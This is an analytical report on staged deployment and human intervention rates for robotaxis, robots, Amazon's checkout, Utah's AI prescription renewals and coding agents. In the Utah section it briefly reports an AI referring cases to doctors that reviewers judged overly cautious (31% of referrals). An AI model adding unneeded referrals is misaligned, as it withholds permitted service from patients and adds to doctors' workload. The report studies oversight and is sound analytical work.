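A company starts on a closed course, where its staff can stage hazards without endangering the public. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), Waymo employees next drive a new area by hand, then let the software drive with a safety driver on board. Waymo removes the safety driver only after a separate review.

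Companies also open their services to riders in stages. In July 2026 Waymo announced that its driverless cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would at first carry only employees. In Houston it began with people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone on 20 August. Companies usually add harder roads last. Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas in the same month, but without freeway trips, because it still had to test on freeways there with nobody at the wheel.

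Starting with a small fleet limits the harm from an undiscovered fault. Suppose a fault injures someone once per 100,000 miles, and engineers need a week to repair it after it first appears. A pilot fleet that drives 7,000 miles a week has about a 7% chance of injuring anyone else during that week. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would injure about 40 people. But a small pilot can also miss the fault, which has a 61% chance of never appearing in a pilot that ends after 50,000 miles.

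### California's permits

California has written some of these steps into law. The DMV decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. The table combines the mileage rules reported in Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) with the conditions in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

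| Permission | Agency | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | The software drives with a safety driver on board | A driver who can take over immediately |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 test miles with a driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Public use under named operating conditions | 50,000 driverless test miles, and no unreasonable risk in the DMV's judgement |
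| Pilot passenger service | CPUC | Rides without fares | Permits from both agencies |
| Driverless passenger deployment | CPUC | Paid rides without a driver | A DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage instead of 50,000. None of the conditions in the table is a limit on interventions.

The mileage rule is a weak test of safety. In Waymo's own comparison, discussed below, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 263,000 miles, which gives them an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. The rule can screen out systems that are clearly not ready, but the DMV has to rely on the company's other evidence to judge anything better.

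Few companies get through all the stages. According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and six have a permit to test without one. Only three have ever received a permit to deploy without a driver, and one, Cruise, has lost it. The companies that advance account for a growing share of the testing. In the year to November 2025, 4.2 million of about 9 million test miles were driverless. That is nearly half, up from about an eighth the year before.

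When two agencies split the decision, an objection can go unconsidered. In early 2026 San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and citing the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, because road safety is the responsibility of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV had already approved the expansion in November 2025, before the blackout. The CPUC's staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved its plan on 14 August 2026.

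### What Waymo's decision rests on

A safety driver can correct bad driving and can also stop the car if the brakes or the main computer fail. Webb and colleagues explain that Waymo installs duplicate steering and braking actuators to handle such failures, along with a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop. These backups have to work before anyone evaluates how well the software drives.

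To judge the driving, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over:

1. The safety driver takes control, and the car records the scene.
2. A simulation continues from that moment with the software still driving.
3. A model of human behaviour predicts how the other road users would have reacted.
4. If the simulation ends in a collision, analysts estimate how severe it would have been.
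5. Waymo combines these simulated collisions with real ones to predict a crash rate, and compares that rate with a human benchmark.

A software version with a lower intervention rate can have a higher predicted crash rate. Suppose two versions each drive a million miles without a real crash. Version A has 200 takeovers, two of which would have ended in a collision if the human had not intervened. Version B has 50 takeovers, five of which would have ended in a collision. B has a quarter of A's intervention rate but two and a half times its predicted crash rate, so A is the better candidate for driving without human backup.

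This method also deals with much of the problem of inattentive safety drivers. If a driver misses an error, the car carries on and the method counts the real outcome. Inattention therefore turns some simulated crashes into real ones, but it doesn't lower the predicted crash rate. The third step is the weak point. Webb and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about how other people would have reacted and about which human benchmark is fair.

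Waymo has since turned its approach into a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out its structure, which covers hazards from the car's design, from its driving and from running the service. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, then listed twelve criteria for approving a release. These include:

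- the predicted crash rate at each level of severity, compared with human drivers;
- the ability to avoid crashes that other road users start, compared with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road;
- compliance with traffic rules;
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists;
- how often the car stops improperly, drives too slowly or gets stranded.

The criteria set a target rate for one kind of intervention, physical retrieval, because they limit strandings, which by Waymo's definition end with someone retrieving the vehicle. The criteria on crashes, traffic rules and pedestrians do not limit takeovers or requests for remote help.

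Waymo also considers trends, but more carefully than in the fifth premise. Reviewers compare a release's predicted crashes with those of earlier releases and look for the engineering work that explains any improvement. This helps them avoid crediting the system for a rate that fell only because the routes got easier.

Outsiders can't check whether Waymo meets its own standard, because it doesn't publish the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The final decision also depends on judgement, since Waymo has no formula that combines all the criteria into one number. Even with this process, Waymo installed the August 2025 update that made some cars drive past school buses, and it opened freeways to the public before its cars could handle roadworks reliably.

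### Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Nuro

| Company | Driverless operation | Public service without a driver | Later restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | First public-road drive in 2015 | Phoenix from 2020, paid rides in San Francisco from August 2023 | Barred from California freeways on 11 November 2026 |
| Cruise | San Francisco from 2020 | Paid rides from June 2022 | California permits suspended on 24 October 2023 |
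| Tesla | Austin, in stages | Austin fleet reported to be running without monitors in August 2026 | – |
| Nuro, with Uber and Lucid | Bay Area tests announced on 24 November 2026 | Planned for early 2027 | – |

Waymo removed its drivers slowly. It began testing in 2009 and made its first driverless trip on a public road in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). Five years later, only about 0.4% of its autonomous miles (74,000 of 20 million) had been driverless. In early 2020, 5% to 10% of its weekly rides in Phoenix had no driver.

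Waymo received a permit for driverless testing in California in late 2018 (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*). According to Automotive Fleet, the permit covered Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco nearly five years later. Waymo has moved much faster in newer cities. In Houston, it opened the service to everyone six months after inviting its first riders. Some of that speed is reasonable because Waymo has experience from other cities, but evidence from those cities applies less well to each new one.

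Cruise expanded more quickly. California allowed it to charge for driverless rides in June 2022, at first only at night and in part of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC cleared both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there, and Cruise agreed.

A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian during a collision on 2 October 2023. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024.

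This accident is strong evidence against relying on the intervention rate alone. Cruise's reported disengagement rate fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020, and that trend was probably real. But it was almost no guide to what a car would do with a person trapped underneath it, because that situation is too rare to affect the rate. A safety driver would very probably have kept the car where it first stopped.

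Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in each car. In March 2026 it told Senator Markey that the service had been "fully autonomous" since it opened. Yet earlier that year most of Tesla's robotaxi service still had supervisors in the cars, and safety vehicles followed some cars, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver*, an article reposted on an investors' forum. By 20 August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*).

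Outsiders had to work out for themselves which stage Tesla had reached, because it has not published criteria like Waymo's or a count of its monitors' interventions. The monitors may have had very little left to do, but the public has no way to know.

The last disengagement rate Nuro reported was three times as high as the one before, which counts against the premise that intervention rates fall. On 24 November 2026, Nuro and Uber announced that they had begun testing Lucid cars in the Bay Area without a safety driver. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) reports that employees will ride first and the public in the first quarter of 2027, later than the original target of late 2026. In Houston the cars still have safety drivers.

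Nuro may have improved a great deal in the intervening year, but California no longer collects disengagement reports, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate recovered before Nuro removed the driver. If Nuro's driverless tests go well, a poor intervention rate will have poorly predicted how soon it could do so.

### Waymo's crash record

Once cars operate without a safety driver, crashes are better evidence than interventions. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars had had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million driverless miles. In September, Waymo updated the figure to 95%, based on 270 million miles through the end of June. It also reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

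The 82% reduction corresponds to the 841 avoided crashes mentioned earlier. Human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The size of the benefit depends on the type of crash. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, its cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, but only 55% fewer police-recorded crashes. Both figures come from the same research, as summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The human benchmark also needs corrections for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes, and researchers have to choose how to make each one.

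Insurance claims avoid some of these choices, because people have a financial reason to file them. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared only with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, so better vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

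Waymo employees helped write both the crash study and the insurance study, so the independent result from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is important. It found 68% fewer crashes, which is a smaller benefit but still a large one. Three other limits apply to Waymo's latest figures:

- They cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and leave out newer cities, where the cars have the least experience.
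- Serious crashes are rare, so the 95% may rest on a handful of events. If human drivers would have had 60 such crashes, Waymo had three, and three more would bring the reduction back to 90%.
- They are still too few miles to settle the question of deaths.

None of this makes it likely that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, because the errors would all have to be in the same direction and very large.

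### Safer on average, but still in need of help

A car can have very few crashes and still request help often, because most requests come from a car that is waiting or could wait. If Waymo's cars contacted an assistant every six miles, which is consistent with its staffing, there would be about 240,000 requests for every injury crash. Halving the requests might not prevent any injuries, and could cause some if engineers did it by making the cars less cautious.

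A good average can also hide a serious danger in one uncommon setting. Suppose a car has 82% fewer injury crashes than a human driver everywhere except in freeway work zones, where it has 50 times as many. If one mile in 10,000 is in a work zone, the overall reduction is still 81.5%. The company could truthfully advertise that figure even though road workers would have good reason to fear its cars. A regulator therefore has to check specific hazards as well as the average.

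### Why California took Waymo off the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. Passengers could use them for trips such as the 45 miles from San Francisco to San Jose's airport. By the following autumn, freeway rides were available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo paused its freeway rides after its cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo changed its software and later resumed the rides.

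On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass a highway patrol car on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which an officer weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. The officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the new incursions had happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. By 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The company stressed that there had been no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

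Waymo then recalled its robotaxis on 20 November. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall covered how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo is fixing both problems with a software update. The freeway ban appears to have remained in force in early December.

The three cars on Route 101 show a risk that human drivers rarely pose. Several human drivers can miss the same sign, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a mistake one car makes is likely to be repeated by others in the same situation. Remote assistance offers little protection against errors like these, which the software doesn't detect.

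Waymo can still test on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" on board, so the order effectively returned its freeway driving to the safety-driver stage. A specialist on board can catch a silent failure. The tests can also supply the evidence the DMV wants that the cars reliably handle roadworks and emergency scenes. By the rule of three, the cars would have to encounter 30,000 closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 10,000, so Waymo will probably also need simulation and staged tests.

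A stage can also be reversed for a few hours. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that self-driving cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. With this power, San Francisco could have kept more cars from joining the queue at dark traffic lights during the blackout.

### Limiting the place or supplying a person

A company can start before its system can handle everything if it limits where the system operates (staged rollout) or has a person step in where the system fails (human backup). In both cases, the company uses experience on the road to decide what comes next. All four companies have combined the two approaches, and removing the safety driver usually means relying more on remote staff.

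Limits work best against hazards that engineers can foresee and locate. A car that never drives on freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if its software would not have recognised the closure. But limits reduce business, and a car can still encounter roadworks, power cuts and police officers directing traffic inside an approved area.

Remote assistance can handle some of these surprises without closing the area, but only when the car detects that it needs help and can wait safely for an answer. Neither remote assistance nor the limits of the approved area prevented the freeway incursions, because the roadworks were inside that area and the cars drove into them anyway. The DMV's order left Waymo with the two remaining options, which were to put a safety driver back in the car or keep it off the freeway.

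An intervention rate is also more useful for deciding whether to remove the safety driver than for deciding whether to expand the operating conditions. Past takeovers are relevant when a company removes the driver from streets where its cars already operate, especially once it has simulated how each would have ended without the takeover. But a low rate on city streets is very little evidence of how the cars will handle closed lanes at 65 mph, so a company adding freeways needs to collect new evidence there with a safety driver on board.

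## Intervention rates in robots, shops and software agents

There is much less public data on intervention rates for robots, shops and software agents than for cars. Of the cases below, only a laundry robot and one group of software users show a falling rate, and both sets of figures come from or favour a company that benefits from the trend. Most of the other cases consist of a single figure.

| Case | Figure | Period | Who supplied it | Trend |
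|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus One's parcel robots | 15 remote interventions per 1,000 picks | Apparently 2023 | The company, which sells the remote help | Single figure |
| Starship's delivery robots | 99% of driving autonomous | About 2019 | The company | Single figure |
| Weave's laundry robot | Half as many interventions after a change in training | Undated | An investor research firm | Fall |
| Amazon's automatic checkout | 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales | May 2022 | A news outlet; Amazon disputes it | Single figure |
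| AI prescription renewals in Utah | Doctors questioned 9% of the AI's approvals | First five months of the 2026 trial | The AI company's own doctors | Single figure |
| Anthropic's coding agent, used by its staff | 5.4 interventions per session, then 3.3 | August to December 2025 | The company | Fall of 39% |
| The same agent, used by customers | Interruptions in 5% of turns for new users, 9% for experienced ones | Late 2025 to early 2026 | The company | Rise with experience |
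| Google DeepMind's code changes | 88% needed a person | October 2026 | The company | Single figure |

### Robots in warehouses, hotels and on pavements

Plus One's robots work so fast that even an intervention rate that sounds low means many interventions a day. If all 250 million picks took place in 2023, each of the 60 robots made about 11,000 a day and needed remote help about 170 times. Plus One Robotics reports that an intervention stops a robot for five to ten seconds, so each robot is stopped for 15 to 30 minutes a day. If each intervention occupies a person for the same time, about one person is busy at any moment for all 60 robots. Remote staff can fix more than 98% of problems, so someone on site may still have to visit each robot three or four times a day. These figures are good evidence that remote help takes little staff time, but they don't show whether the robots need less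 of it than they used to, because the firm gives no rate for any other year.

Starship Technologies had 200 small robots delivering goods along pavements around 2019. A spokesman quoted in *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, said they "drive 99% autonomously" but did not explain what the percentage measured. If it measured time, a robot out for ten hours a day needs six minutes of help. If it measured trips, a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day needs help once every five days.

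Cognicept Systems, a start-up in Singapore, supplied remote operators for 60 hotel delivery robots. It expected to cut the robots' failure rates from around 25% in some cases to 1%, but by having operators step in, not by reducing the need for them. If a robot would fail on 25 of every 100 jobs without help, operators would have to rescue it about 24 times. Cognicept also hoped to train software on these rescues, so that the software could solve some problems before an operator had to.

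Cognicept's chief executive, Michael Sayre, estimated that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator busy, so a small manufacturer saves money by sharing operators with others. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, pointed out that a manufacturer that hands its interventions to another firm loses direct knowledge of when its robots need help. The fourth premise depends largely on that knowledge. Starship kept its interventions in-house.

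Some interventions teach a robot very little. A drunk wedding guest carried one of the hotel robots to his room to show his friends, and an operator had to tell the hotel where to find it.

An operator can also withdraw robots instead of staff. In 2019, the Henn Na Hotel in Japan withdrew 120 of its 240 robots and gave their jobs back to humans. Its robotic room assistants had been waking guests by responding to snoring as if it were a request.

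Among these commercial robots, only Weave Robotics' laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, has a reported fall in interventions. When it gets stuck, a remote specialist spends five to ten seconds fixing the fold. According to Sacra's *Intervention decline drives Weave margins*, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50% after Weave added its own laundry data to the robot's initial training.

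Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, gives no dates, number of garments or starting rate. A 50% improvement could mean a drop from ten interventions per load to five, or from ten per 1,000 loads to five, and only a robot with the second rate could work alone for most of the day. The figure also describes a single improvement, and the long-tail model suggests later ones will be harder.

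Weave's profit margin can improve even if its fleet grows faster than interventions per robot fall, though Sacra argues otherwise. Suppose 100 robots each need 40 interventions a day, and a year later 400 robots each need 20. Total interventions double, from 4,000 to 8,000 a day, but the cost of help per robot halves. If customers pay the same as before, each robot earns more.

### Why laundry is more forgiving than driving

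A folding robot can stop with a shirt half folded and wait as long as necessary for help. If the fold is bad, a person can shake out the shirt and start again. Even a failure the robot doesn't detect does little harm, because the owner finds a crumpled shirt in the pile. If the robot ruins one fold in 100 without detecting it, 10,000 shirts will include 100 bad folds, which a person can redo in about 17 minutes at ten seconds each.

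A car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in the five seconds Weave's specialist needs for a quick fix, and nobody can undo a collision. A car company therefore has to make dangerous errors extremely rare before it removes the safety driver. Weave, by contrast, can deploy a robot that still fails many times a day.

Frequent, harmless failures also make progress easier to measure. A robot that folds 100 garments a day and needs help with one in ten produces about 300 interventions a month. If the intervention rate halves, the company will know within weeks. An operator whose cars have one serious error per million miles has to wait far longer for the same evidence.

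These advantages apply to folding, but not to everything a robot does in a home. Knocking over a candle or rolling into a toddler is more like a mistake made by a self-driving car. Remote help also lets a stranger look around the house through the robot's cameras, a privacy problem raised in the ACM article by Bilge Mutlu, who studies how people interact with computers and robots at the University of Wisconsin. A rival company, Sunday, avoids remote operation in homes. It pays people to collect training data with special gloves before its robot goes on sale, whereas Weave pays for remote help now in return for experience in real homes.

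### Amazon's checkout

Mistakes on a shopping bill are also easy to correct, which makes Amazon's experience with Just Walk Out discouraging. In shops with this system, customers take what they want and leave. Software works out what they took, and the receipt arrives by email afterwards, so a human can check a doubtful bill without making anyone wait.

In mid-May 2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, according to a report by the news site The Information, quoted by Retail Insight Network. Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50, so the company would have had to cut the rate by a factor of 14 to 35.

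The number became famous in 2024, when it was nearly two years old. The reporter, Theo Wayt, recalls in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that the story had appeared the previous May and most people had ignored it. Many later articles gave the impression that more than 1,000 people in India were watching shoppers remotely.

Amazon called these reports "erroneous", according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*. Amazon said that companies continuously improve most AI systems by labelling real and artificial data. It had acknowledged to The Information that its staff in India validated some transactions, but it disputed how many people did this work and how many sales they reviewed.

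A review counts as an intervention if an employee checks or corrects a customer's bill, but not if the employee labels last week's video to train the software, because the label doesn't change that sale. If 600 of the 700 reviews per 1,000 sales were only for training, the intervention rate was 100 per 1,000 sales, still at least twice the target. People may also have looked at fewer than 70% of sales, since one large basket could require several reviews.

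*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, citing The Information, reports that Amazon did not improve the system as quickly as it expected. This suggests slow progress up to 2022, but a single rate is not enough to tell how slow it was or what happened afterwards.

Accounts also differ on why Amazon scaled the system back in 2024. Retail Insight Network blames the amount of human labelling, which did not improve the model enough. Amazon executive Tony Hoggett said that people with a full grocery basket want to see the total before they leave. Amazon continued to license Just Walk Out to other retailers and planned to add more shops that year, which suggests that human review had not made it too expensive everywhere. Both explanations could be true, because a large grocery basket gives the software more chances to make a mistake than a sandwich and a drink do.

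### Prescription renewals in Utah

Amazon had a target for reducing human review, while Utah has put a schedule for reducing it into a contract. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been using AI in Utah to renew prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed professional has already issued. The AI asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It may not change a treatment, start a new one or renew controlled drugs, and it has to refer complicated cases to a doctor.

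The schedule is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
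| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers for the first two phases, but Fortune (2026) reports that doctors will review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The contract lists roughly 190 drugs in nine classes, including painkillers, antidepressants and drugs that prevent blood clots. If each class needed its own 250 reviews, doctors would check 2,250 renewals in advance. With only 250 patients in total, they might see hundreds of requests for blood-pressure pills and almost none for anticoagulants, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding.

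By the rule of three, 250 perfect results would show only that the rate of harmful renewals is below about 1.2%. An AI that makes one harmful renewal in 500 would have a 61% chance of getting through the first phase without any. After 1,250 perfect results, the upper limit would be 0.24%, which still allows 48 harmful renewals among 20,000. Doctronic's founders hope that tens of thousands of patients will use the system in its first year.

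The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, promises that the second phase will start only after the first has shown consistent safety. The state has fixed the minimum number of patients in advance but can decide later what results are good enough. Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused, saying a doctor was still approving every renewal.

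Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to TechTarget, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

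Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72, including about two that neither doctor considered appropriate on the information available. Under phase three, most such renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor's review. The consequences may be mild. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that no disagreement between the AI and the doctors had carried more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". But Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

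The intervention rate will drop sharply in phase three even if the AI does not improve. In phase one, doctors handle all 100 requests. In phase three, they would handle the 28 referrals and between four and seven of the approvals, or about a third of all requests. Doctronic could lower the rate further by making the AI less cautious, as its co-founder Adam Oskowitz has suggested. If the AI stopped referring only the cases that reviewers thought it should not have referred, doctors would still handle about a quarter of requests. A less cautious AI would probably also approve some cases that did need a doctor.

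The trial was still in phase one after seven months, so the state has not treated the schedule as binding regardless of the results. That is an advantage over companies that decide privately when to remove a safety driver. By October 2026 the state's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Software agents

Software agents are AI programs that use tools, for example to run code or send messages. The most detailed public data on how often people intervene come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could instead approve all actions automatically and interrupt if something went wrong.

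People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

The two trends are compatible because a user who approves each action can stop a mistake without interrupting the agent. Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions, five of which are mistakes. One user checks every action beforehand, while another watches the agent run. Each catches three of the mistakes, but only the second user interrupts the agent to do so.

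| | Checks every action | Watches and interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 97 | 0 |
| Refusals | 3 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 0 | 3 |
| All interventions | 100 | 3 |
| Mistakes that go ahead | 2 | 2 |

Interruptions rise from zero to three and total interventions fall from 100 to three, although the agent is equally good in both columns. Anthropic's data do not show whether real users who stop checking each action still catch as many mistakes, so the data cannot show whether the change is safe.

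Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That is plausible, but Anthropic also acknowledges that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The mix of users also affects the data on automatic approval, which cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had therefore averaged about five a day, and may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

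Many interruptions had little to do with mistakes. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, much as a driverless car contacts remote assistance. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that it can detect some of its own uncertainty, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

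The clearest fall in interventions comes from Anthropic's own employees. Between August and December 2025, they reduced their average from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Success should not rise if people merely stop paying attention, so the doubling makes the fall in interventions more convincing. This is the best evidence here that a system can need less help while doing better work.

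Still, the evidence covers five months at the company that makes the product, and the company used Claude itself to judge which tasks had succeeded. The amount of work in a session can also vary. If employees had spread the same 65 interventions over 20 sessions instead of 12, the rate would have fallen by about the same amount. And the employees were gaining experience while the software improved, so the fall reflects both.

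Users' habits can change the amount of human input even between software releases. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects were part of the reason. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled within about a month.

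Coding suits early deployment for some of the same reasons as laundry, since people can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in at most 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, partly because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

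Later figures for Claude Code will be hard to compare with these. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making an automatic check, rather than permission prompts, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. A person who used to approve 100 actions a day may now approve none, so the intervention rate falls even though the agent is the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts, which suggests that many clicked without reading. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

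### Code changes and the missing log

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. This single figure counts changes with any human input, however small. If interventions were spread randomly over code changes, 88% would correspond to an average of about 2.1 per change, and halving that average would still leave 65% of changes with at least one. DeepMind's engineers could therefore be doing much less than before without much effect on the percentage.

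Pan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that researchers still lack a long-term log of both agents' failures in real use and the amount of work the agents did. Such a log would show how often agents fail over the long run. Registries of AI incidents help engineers find similar cases, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they do not record the amount of work.

Laboratory tests cannot fill this gap, because researchers choose which faults to introduce and don't know how often those faults occur in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues want operators to record each failure together with the hours worked or actions taken, the software version, and the agent's tools, memory and permission settings. Anthropic has some of this data for Claude Code, but it has published only averages over a few months. For agents that other companies build on its models, it cannot reliably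 link separate requests into sessions. The permission settings are essential, because without them an analyst could mistake the disappearance of prompts in August 2026 for an improvement in the agent.
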